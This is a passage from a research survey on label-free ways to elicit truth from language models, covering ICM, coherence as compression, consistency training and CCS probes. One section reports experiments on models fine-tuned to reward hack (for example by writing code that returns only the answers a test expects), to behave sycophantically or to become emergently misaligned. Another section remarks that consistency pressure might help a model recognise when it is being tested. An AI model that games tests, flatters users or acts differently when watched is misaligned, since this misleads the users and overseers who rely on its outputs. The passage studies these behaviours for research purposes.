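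Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which one poem mentioned the sun, and they always counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since no base model connects a poem's quality with the sun. They say that ICM can find a concept only if it is salient to the model, meaning that it stands out in the model's representation of the data. Canavan and colleagues later tested the reverse problem, in which something other than truth stands out.

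Moral judgements seem to be salient enough for ICM to recover. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on 2,024 everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With each of four open models, the labels matched the crowdsourced answers at least 81% of the time, more often than the answers from the chat versions of the same models did. Gains were smallest on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, where agreement for Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 52% to 60%. The answers in these tests record what people think, so a method that recovers common opinion would score perfectly whether or not that opinion is right.

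### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. They scored each method by how much it recovers of the accuracy gap between a model given no examples and one given golden labels. If a model is right 50% of the time without examples and 70% with golden labels, a method that reaches 66% recovers 80% of the gap. They used the labels both as examples in a few-shot prompt and as training data for fine-tuning.

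| Source of labels | Gap recovered by few-shot prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The few-shot prompts in the first row carry no information about which answers are right. They help by showing the model what the task looks like and that it should reply "True" or "False". On Alpaca, the model given a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of its score with golden examples. On GSM8K, it reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with golden ones.

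Bootstrapping closes most of the remaining gap. The model first labels some examples without help. The researchers put eight of these in a prompt, half labelled true and half false, and use it to label a new batch. Examples from that batch then go into a longer prompt. Between rounds, the researchers remove contradictions. For each maths problem, for example, they mark the solution the model is most confident in as true, along with any others that reach the same number, and mark the rest false. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the model's unaided labels after removing contradictions worked almost as well as fine-tuning on golden labels, even without bootstrapping.

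None of these methods computes mutual predictability. Commenting on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, a researcher who mentored follow-up experiments says they have become more sceptical that mutual predictability is "load-bearing". It may still contribute indirectly, because each round of bootstrapping picks labels that the earlier ones make probable, which tends to raise the mutual predictability of the set. Shrivastava and colleagues show that ICM's slow search is not needed to get the benefit on these tasks. A probe they built on the same principle did about as well as contrast-consistent search.

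With more data, the label-free methods fell behind. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples per task. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think a large set of golden labels teaches the model something new, which its own labels can't do. They didn't run ICM with this much data, so we don't know whether it would have kept up with golden labels.

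They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked some of the ground truth. The consistency rule was meant to forbid two different true answers to a question, but it required answers with the same golden label to get the same predicted label, and answers with opposite golden labels to get opposite ones. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and four of the proposed answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, are wrong. The intended rule would allow five labellings, with either one true answer or none. The rule in use allows only two, all true or all false. A model that knows Rome is the capital of Italy can then label all four correctly without knowing anything about Saint Petersburg. Wen and colleagues had found that dropping the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak probably explains only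 part of the 90.9%.

The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which lowered the untrained models' scores and made the method look better by comparison. Llama models normally produce a word together with the space before it, so when a prompt ends in a space, as in "The capital of France is ", the model predicts a number and continues with a distance from Spain. Removing the space slightly improved answers to prompts without examples, and it helped more when the prompts included randomly labelled examples. On the blog posts, Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for the untrained model, but it scored about 75% in the new experiments, within about three points of the score with golden labels.

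The search proved hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and declined to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. One could stop the search at its peak, but identifying the peak requires golden labels. Alizadeh and colleagues succeeded with four other combinations of model and data, which suggests that the method can work, though perhaps not reliably.

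ICM also needs a lot of computation. For each label it proposes, it has to recompute the probability of every label already in the set. With 256 examples and one proposal each, that takes about 256² / 2 ≈ 33,000 runs of the model, and ten times as many examples would take a hundred times as many runs. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-weight Llama took hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. For this reason, Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their own tests.

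### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation of why any of this works. If a text has probability P under some model, an ideal compression scheme based on that model stores it in −log₂ P bits, so probable texts get short descriptions. The same goes for a complete set of answers, one to each question. Qiu and colleagues define its coherence as

coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

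which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description. Mutual predictability has almost the same formula, but predicts each answer from all the others and not only from those before it.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and a third sauce on burgers, and between ketchup and a third sauce on fries. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3 and takes 1.74 bits to describe, while mustard with ketchup has a probability of 0.175 and takes 2.51 bits. So the most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made by choosing the most likely answer to each question separately. This helps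 if the individual answers contain scattered mistakes and the rest fit together because they are true.

The probabilities come from a pretrained model, which Qiu and colleagues call the prior. Their main theorem concerns a procedure that uses the prior and some golden labels. It picks the set of answers that scores best on the labelled questions after subtracting a penalty that grows with the length of the set's description under the prior. The theorem gives a lower bound on the chosen set's accuracy that holds with probability 1 − δ. This bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. A pretrained model is the natural choice because no other available model has learned from as large a sample of that process.

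The theorem's guarantee is limited. It requires labelled questions drawn at random, and it applies only if δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length, which makes the guaranteed minimum accuracy very low. For example, 1,000 answers that the prior predicts at 0.9 each have a description length of 152 bits. If "much larger" means ten times larger, the theorem subtracts √(2 × 1,520 / N) from the accuracy, where N is the number of labelled questions. This is more than 1 unless N is above 3,040, so with fewer labels the guaranteed minimum is negative. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong, and that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may still do worse than others in typical cases. The theorem gives a reason to prefer one prior to another, but we can't use it to predict how accurate the answers will be.

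ICM uses no labelled questions. For that case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a search for answers that cohere with the pretrained model is also a search for answers that agree with its training text. Their heuristic argument is that the model has already absorbed many correct answers from that text. The conjecture holds only if the number of new questions is in proportion to the number of relevant examples the model has learned from.

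Their experiments give the theory some support. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to write honest solutions to hard maths problems, and also wrong solutions that were meant to be convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion weights assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when it read each solution separately. But reading related solutions together raised the probability of the honest ones more. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and a model that had learned to deceive might write more consistent ones.

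The kind of judge also matters. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends mutual predictability to free-form answers by measuring how well a judge model can predict a chatbot's answer to one question from its answers to others. The resulting scores tracked the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, which ranks them by users' votes. Larger base-model judges matched the ratings more closely, while larger chat-model judges matched them less closely. This fits the theory if training on human preferences moves a model away from the process that generates true answers. But the votes also express human preferences, so the ratings are a poor substitute for ground truth.

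### If the prior itself favours a falsehood

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that the most coherent set of answers might be a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories contradict what the model learned in pretraining and therefore start with a long description. They argue that the set of true answers only needs a shorter description than the average set drawn from the prior, even if the truth isn't the model's most likely answer to every question. If this condition fails, the guarantee becomes empty and the search may settle on a set of answers that is coherent but false.

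The condition seems too weak for a search without labels, because the true answers have to score better than every false set, not just the average one. Suppose 99% of the writers in the training text get 90% of a subject's yes-no questions right and make their mistakes at random. The other 1% follow a doctrine that is wrong about every question, and they repeat it accurately 95% of the time. A model that has learned this text perfectly will answer a single question correctly about 89% of the time. The table gives the description length of two complete sets of answers.

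| Number of questions | All answers true | All answers from the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 bits | 7.4 bits |
| 100 | 15.2 bits | 14.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 152 bits | 81 bits |

The doctrine's description starts 6.6 bits longer because so few people believe it. Each answer then takes fewer bits than a true one because the doctrine's followers are more predictable, so from about 85 questions on the doctrine has the shorter description. The truth easily meets Qiu and colleagues' condition, since an average set of 1,000 answers from this model takes about 467 bits. Mutual predictability ignores how rare the view is as a whole, so it favours the doctrine with only ten questions. Given nine of the doctrine's answers, the model assigns nearly all its probability to the doctrine's followers being the writers and gives the tenth answer a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.9 for a tenth true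 answer after nine true ones. A few golden labels would show that the doctrine is false, but a label-free method doesn't have any.

Qiu and colleagues warn that a search with too many questions from one narrow field can ruin accuracy, and they recommend using fewer questions or stopping early. They saw signs of over-optimization in two of their own experiments. In one, a Llama model with a billion weights kept rewriting its answers to 100 maths problems after reading its answers to some of the others. Its accuracy rose from 25% to an average peak of 46%, then fell to 36% by the last round. In the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as an invitation to explore "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical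 becoming". The researchers say they picked the set-up in which this effect was clearest. The experiment measured style, not accuracy, but it shows that a search can settle on a pattern that doesn't suit most of the questions.

So it matters whether pretraining gives a model a preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on text that solved each maths problem twice, once correctly and once wrongly. In some texts the errors were random, and in others they all followed one false rule. Krestnikov measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. With random errors, a model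 with 86 million weights scored 59.0%. With a single false rule it scored 48.8%, and smaller models did no better. These scores fell slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter. Larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, also showed no preference for the truth over the false rule.

Krestnikov's results fit the worry about coherent falsehoods better than they fit the theory of short descriptions. In a test designed to reveal an effect of description length, false rules that took more numbers to store did not lose more probability to the correct solution, and Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that they would. The correct solution did get 55.6% of the probability against one false rule of a different design, and nobody has explained why. The models preferred the false solution much more often when the false rule was more common, in 72% of pairs when 60% of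 the solutions followed it and in 90% when 80% did. These models are far smaller than commercial ones.

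## What does training a model to agree with itself do to its accuracy?

Internal coherence maximization uses coherence to choose labels and then trains on them in the ordinary way. Consistency training instead trains the model directly to give outputs that agree across related inputs or across several attempts at the same input. A model can learn to agree with itself on wrong answers as easily as on right ones, so the effect on accuracy depends on which answer the others are trained to match.

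### A score for agreement

Ordinary training scores each output by itself, so it can't detect a mismatch between two outputs. Pres and colleagues propose adding a score for groups of outputs. For two related inputs x₁ and x₂ with outputs y₁ and y₂, training would maximize

L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here θ is the model's weights, and L is an ordinary objective, such as the probability the model gives to labelled answers. φ is the consistency score, which is −1 if the outputs break the rule that should relate them and 0 otherwise. E averages this score over the outputs the model might produce, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

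Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability p when someone asks for Australia's capital, and with probability q when the person adds that they think it is Sydney. Otherwise it answers "Sydney". The two answers agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, this is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, so the average of φ is −0.66. The average reaches its maximum of 0 if the model always answers Canberra or always answers Sydney. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, a small increase in q raises the average, but so does a small decrease in p. Training on φ alone would therefore make the model less accurate when nobody has given it a hint. L or some other part of the method has to keep the unhinted answer from changing.

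Pres and colleagues argue that it is easier to state how two answers should relate than to state the right answer, and that today's models can judge whether two answers fit together. They also expect a model trained on some kinds of consistency to become more consistent in general, just as training on some instructions makes a model better at following others.

They concede that enforcing consistency might produce useless answers, which L is there to prevent, and might also make a model rigid where it should respond to context. If people's ratings define what counts as consistent, the weaknesses of training on human ratings will return. Very strong pressure for consistency might also lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognize when people are testing it.

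### Ignoring a hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and keep its answer, usually with step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
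3. Fine-tune the model to give the answer from step 1 when it sees the question from step 2.

The target answer is fixed before training starts, so training moves the hinted answer towards the unhinted one. Because the cue sometimes points to the right option, the model learns to ignore the cue rather than contradict it.

The researchers trained the model on 10,000 such examples, with only one kind of cue (a user suggesting an answer), and tested it on different question sets with nine kinds. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it. For the question "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, they measured how often the model changed its answer. They trained a control model on its own answers to questions without cues.

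| Cue | Untrained | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A black square marks the right option in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

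The training also removed many errors that a reader would struggle to spot. The researchers couldn't tell which answers to a set of hard questions were right, but they could tell whether an explanation was internally consistent and supported its conclusion. The share of explanations that argued coherently for the wrong answer suggested by the cue fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% after. A coherence test can catch such an explanation only by comparing it with the one the model gives without the cue.

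On questions without hints, accuracy was 62.9% before training and 61.5% after (61.1% for the control). This is expected, because the training targets are the model's own answers and the method never checks whether they are correct. A model that perfectly reproduced its original unhinted answers would still get 37% of these questions wrong, with or without a hint.

Training on one cue helped with most of the others, but the model became no more consistent across paraphrases. The researchers wrote ten versions of each question and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after, the same as for the control. The model also got worse at tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistake, falling from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that it had learned to ignore some things it should have paid attention to.

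*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Google's Gemma and Gemini models and compared it with a version that trains the model's activations on the hinted prompt to match the original model's activations on the plain one. The loss in this version is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over all layers and over the text that ends both prompts. In a preliminary test without training, the researchers copied the plain prompt's activations into a small Gemma model while it read the hinted prompt. The model then resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%.

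They also tried training on hinted prompts with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, instead of the model's own answers. In the table, "resists" is how often the model avoids the wrong answer that the user suggests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, given without hints.

| Source of the target | Gemma 3 27B resists | Its MMLU accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash resists | Its MMLU accuracy |
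|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| The model's own answers | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| The model's own activations | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

When the targets were the models' own answers or activations, general accuracy changed by no more than about three points. When Gemini was trained on the weaker model's answers, it lost 24 points on MMLU and became easier to sway. So the trained model inherits the quality of its targets. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that these methods assume the model behaves well on the plain prompt, and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe. In their experiments on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), they kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request. This filtering doesn't require golden labels because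 refusals are easy to recognize, whereas a similar filter for factual questions would require the right answers.

### Training on what follows

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) uses logical relations between different claims to train a model. The method starts with seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model. The model writes statements that follow from each seed and statements that contradict it. Given a few labelled examples, it then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method picks the most probable set of truth values that is consistent with the logical relations, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

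One of their examples is the false seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the implied claim that the UK is famous for country music 0.3, and the contradictory claim that country music originated in the United States 0.8 (I made up these probabilities). If the seed is true, the implied claim must be true and the contradictory one false, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the other two claims can take their more likely values, for a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The method therefore marks the seed as false, although the seed's own probability of 0.6 would have marked it as true.

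Truth also spreads from a seed to the claims it implies. If a seed has a probability of 0.95, the method will accept an implied claim that the model rates at only 0.4, because accepting both scores 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, far more than the 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for rejecting both. But if the model rates a seed at 0.4, the method will reject it however many likely claims follow from it, because they can all be true even if the seed is false. Agreement between Lewis's witnesses raises the probability of their story, whereas here it only avoids giving the method a reason to reject the seed.

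The researchers tested the method with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims about people, places and things. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with four labelled examples in the prompt | 71.7% |
| 93 seed statements that the model wrote | 80.0% |
| 586 statements, including implications and contradictions | 83.5% |
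| The same, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| 20 golden labels, no generated statements | 77.2% |
| 20 golden labels and the 586 statements | 84.9% |

When the model wrote its own seeds, the method raised accuracy by almost 12 points and beat fine-tuning on 20 golden labels. About 8 of those points came from training on the seeds alone. The further gain from adding implications and contradictions was within the variation between runs. Without the consistency step, which checks for contradictions, training on these extra statements gave lower accuracy than training on the seeds alone, so the check at least prevented that loss.

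Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version improves accuracy under two conditions. When the model generates a question from a seed, the seed's answer must be correct with probability at least p\*. Seeing a correct seed must also raise the model's chance of answering the generated question correctly from p to more than p/p\*. For example, if 80% of the seed answers are right and the model normally gets the question right half the time, a correct seed has to raise its accuracy above 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The trained model learns to give the answers it gave when it saw the seeds, so it is right more than 0.8 × 62.5% = 50% of the time. This ignores any right answers that followed wrong seeds, which can only help. The simplified version leaves out the consistency step, so in the proof the gain comes from reliable seeds that help with related questions, not from removing contradictions.

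The same procedure can insert new information into a model if the researchers fix the seed as true and train on whatever follows from it. In most of these tests the seeds are deliberately false, like the one about country music, so that the researchers can be sure the model hasn't already learned them. If the method works, the model answers related questions as if the seed were true.

### Starting from a model that misbehaves

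In all these experiments, the model started out with mostly good answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked at what happens when it doesn't. They tested seven methods on 108 versions of open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, each fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways:

- *Reward hacking.* The model exploits flaws in how someone scores its work, for instance by writing code that returns only the answers a test expects.
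- *Emergent misalignment.* The model learned to give risky financial advice, and became harmful on unrelated subjects too.
- *Sycophancy.* The model learned to confirm users' correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors, and then also confirmed wrong ones.
- *Spurious correlation.* The model learned that restaurant reviews that mention "ambiance" are positive.

Five of the methods have the misbehaving model answer new prompts, use some form of agreement to choose or improve the answers, and fine-tune the model on the result. For example, self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one that the model gives the highest average probability per word. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives the same one after step-by-step reasoning or in a structured format. The other two methods are output and activation consistency training. As a control, the researchers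 fine-tuned each model on its own most predictable answer to each prompt, with no selection.

The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehavior, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion weights.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: own answers, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
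| Diverse decoding (a separate model picks from three kinds of answer) | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement (the model revises its draft) | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding (the model grades its answer) | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| Output consistency | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 |
| Activation consistency | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 |

Results varied a lot between runs, so Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which misbehavior fell. Across all seven methods, it fell in 63% of runs for reward hacking, 72% for emergent misalignment, 25% for sycophancy, and 50% for spurious correlations. A rate of 50% is what we would expect if the training had no systematic effect.

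The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict the results of Chua et al. and Irpan et al., who reduced it with the same two kinds of training. Africa and Mani explain the difference by saying that their models were already sycophantic, so even their answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic. This explanation may be incomplete, because the plain prompt they show as an example only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with.

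They prove when choosing among answers does harm. Suppose a method samples k answers and trains on the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the share of answers with score s that are misaligned. If η never falls as s increases, the misalignment rate after selection never falls as k grows, so selection can't lower it. If η never rises as s increases, the rate never rises as k grows. This is because the best of k scores tends to be higher than a single score: the chance that all k are at or below t is P(S ≤ t)ᵏ, which is at most P(S ≤ t). The misalignment rate after selection is the average of η over these best scores, so it moves in the same direction as η.

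For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 80% of these are misaligned, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. The overall rate is 60%. When the highest-scoring of three candidates is selected, at least one has a high score 87.5% of the time, so the misalignment rate after selection is 0.875 × 80% + 0.125 × 40% = 75%. If both groups had been 60% misaligned, selection would have changed nothing. The proof holds for any fault η measures, including wrong answers. Training on a model's most confident answers therefore raises accuracy if the model tends to be more confident when it is right, and lowers accuracy if it tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

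In the experiments, η usually varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection should have had little effect. Using one candidate, which removes selection, reduced reward hacking about as well as using more. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, self-rewarding reduced it by 22 points with one candidate and made no difference with eight.

Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from training on the model's own outputs, whose overall mix differs from what the model would otherwise produce. The control supports this for reward hacking, where it did better than three of the five selection or revision methods. It explains much less of the large drops from diverse decoding or from output and activation consistency. The control also didn't increase average sycophancy, which Africa and Mani take as evidence that selection and revision cause the increase.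 That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a flat η, at least for the methods that select by score. The comparison is also weak, because only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control, and the control generated its answers less randomly than most of the other methods.

They suggest that reward hacking is less uniform than sycophancy. They had Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights label the same prompts, and found that the labels diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms, from guessing the test cases to repeating a question to inflate a count. If so, training for agreement would weaken scattered faults and strengthen uniform ones, much as a search for mutually predictable labels favours a doctrine that its followers all repeat in the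 same way. The evidence is indirect because it compares two models with each other rather than one model under different conditions, and because answers to open-ended tasks would probably vary more than answers to sums even if no model misbehaved.

The results also depended on model size and earlier training. In models with 70 billion weights, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, perhaps because larger models hack more uniformly. With the five selection and revision methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the 8-billion-weight Llama base model but hardly changed (−0.2 points) in the version that its developers had already trained as an assistant.

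The largest improvements may also have come with a large loss of general ability. After output or activation consistency training, average accuracy on MMLU was 26% or 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The other methods left it at about 52%. These figures need some caution because the paper's breakdown by model gives much lower scores for the same runs. The models trained for output or activation consistency may have stopped reward hacking mainly because they could no longer do most tasks.

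### Training against a bookmaker

The theorem by Dragonevskiy about two groups of writers who disagree and differ in style has a short proof. Say that the half who assert the claim write formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and the half who deny it with probability (1 − ρ)/2. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a formal text comes from the first group is

½ · (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [½ · (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ · (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2

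because the bracket adds up to ½. This is the model's credence in the claim when the question is formal and, by the same reasoning, its credence is (1 − ρ)/2 when the question is informal. With ρ = 0.4, these are the 0.7 and 0.3 of the earlier example. Within each style, the credences in the claim and its negation add up to 1, so a negation check finds nothing wrong. But a trader can buy a €1 ticket on the claim at the informal price of €0.30 and sell one at the formal price of €0.70. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps €0.40 whether or not the claim is true.

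Dragonevskiy agrees that the model is reasonable to treat style as evidence about who is writing, but argues that a user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true, which is what users want to know. Predicting text never involves comparing the two credences, so only an additional training term can bring them together. That term would still not show which group of writers is right.

In a single-author study of small models, Dragonevskiy added a term of this kind to an objective that trains the model to answer questions about facts whose truth is known. The term is the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the model's credences in a claim and its negation, or in the same claim posed as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. The tests used new facts and questions that require chaining several comparisons, such as who is older than whom.

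| Training of a 1.5-billion-weight model | Runs | Typical guaranteed profit on negations | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Facts and betting | 4 | 0.003 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts only, second experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts, betting and calibration | 10 | 0.0015 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

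In the first experiment, two of the four runs with betting collapsed, and their accuracy on chains fell to the level of guessing. The collapsed models were almost perfectly coherent. Some gave nearly every claim a credence of 0.5, and others gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but were unrelated to the truth. Accuracy dominance doesn't protect against this, because coherent credences satisfy the betting term equally well however far they are from the starting point.

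The second experiment added a calibration term, which penalizes the squared error of credences in claims whose truth is known. It also gave betting less weight and kept the best version of each model, judged partly on labelled facts. Eight of ten runs were then stable, and four runs that restored the original weight on betting were also stable on average. Training with the calibration term alone had no effect on disagreements between the two question formats, so the betting term was responsible for that improvement. On negations, the calibration term alone removed more than half of the guaranteed profit.

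Most of the gain in accuracy came from the labelled facts. Adding betting and calibration to training on facts alone raised accuracy on new facts by 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs, and the calibration term itself uses labels. A good coherence score can also be misleading. Before this training, a model with seven billion weights already had almost perfectly coherent credences in most kinds of related claims, but it was close to certain about nearly everything. SmolLM3, another small model, was much less sure about invented people and places than about real ones, as it should be.

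Dragonevskiy says that the method does not correct factual errors. For example, someone who believes that the Earth is flat and reasons consistently from that belief will never lose to a bookmaker who exploits only logical inconsistencies.

### When the model is its own ground truth

Questions about the model itself are different, because its own behavior determines the right answer. In *Self-CTRL*, a follow-up to the position paper, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a hundred named coins, each with its own bias towards heads or tails. For half of the coins, the model saw only sequences of flips and wasn't told the bias. It could imitate these coins well but couldn't say how biased they were. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that predicted the flips it generated itself. On coins left out of this training, the fit between the stated bias and the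 model's own flips (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.62.

In another experiment, the model stated rules about which requests it would refuse. After it was trained to make the rules fit its behavior, a second model could predict its refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. Training its behavior to fit the rules instead reduced its failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. This made the model safer only because its stated rules were good.

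## Do these methods find truth or whatever feature stands out most?

Label-free methods for finding truth sort questions correctly only if they pick up truth rather than some other pattern in the model. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that contrast-consistent search (CCS) does nothing to ensure this. They proved that its loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions, and built datasets in which the probes found a different feature.

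### What the theorems prove

A yes-or-no feature is any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of words. The first theorem is that for every such feature, some probe sorts the questions by it and has a loss of zero, the lowest possible value.

The proof constructs the probe. It gives the text with the first answer a probability of h(q), and the text with the second answer a probability of 1 − h(q). The two always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The averaged prediction is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q), so the probe answers yes to exactly those questions that have the feature. Here is the probe for an even number of words:

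| Question | Right answer | Even number of words? | Probability of the "yes" text | Probability of the "no" text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Do whales lay eggs? | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is perfect and two of the three answers are wrong.

The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any way of answering the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. The new probe keeps the original outputs wherever they already give the desired answer, and elsewhere replaces each output p with 1 − p. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from yes to no. The original outputs add up to 1.1 and the new ones to 0.9, so both miss 1 by 0.1 and the consistency loss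 is unchanged.

The researchers use a corrected confidence loss, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The original version rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, which they regard as an unmotivated bias. Replacing p with 1 − p only rearranges the four numbers in the corrected version, so the loss stays the same. The argument also works for the original loss if we swap the two outputs instead, because neither term of that loss depends on their order.

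Both theorems show only that such probes exist. A real CCS probe computes its outputs from the model's activations, with one weight per activation, so it may not be able to express every feature. This restriction is weak on the training questions when the probe has more weights than there are training texts. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions, or 1,200 texts, and GPT-J has 4,096 activations per text. Some choice of weights will then generally produce almost any pattern of answers on the training questions, though an arbitrary pattern won't carry over to new ones.

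The theorems also don't determine which of these probes training will find. Farquhar and colleagues say that this depends on the model, the prompt and the optimisation procedure, none of which offers a guarantee. They expect training to find the most prominent feature, which may or may not be truth. This agrees with Schouten and Bloem's finding that the confidence loss pushes a probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. So if CCS finds the truth, it does so because truth happens to be prominent in the activations, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

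### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, a standard clustering method. They ran each method from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

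The first experiment tested whether the methods could classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means then sorted the reviews by the added word. Results for the CCS probes were mixed, but many detected the word with 100% accuracy. All three methods fell to about 50% accuracy on sentiment, although they had done well on the ordinary prompts. A supervised probe could still classify sentiment, so the activations contained that information.

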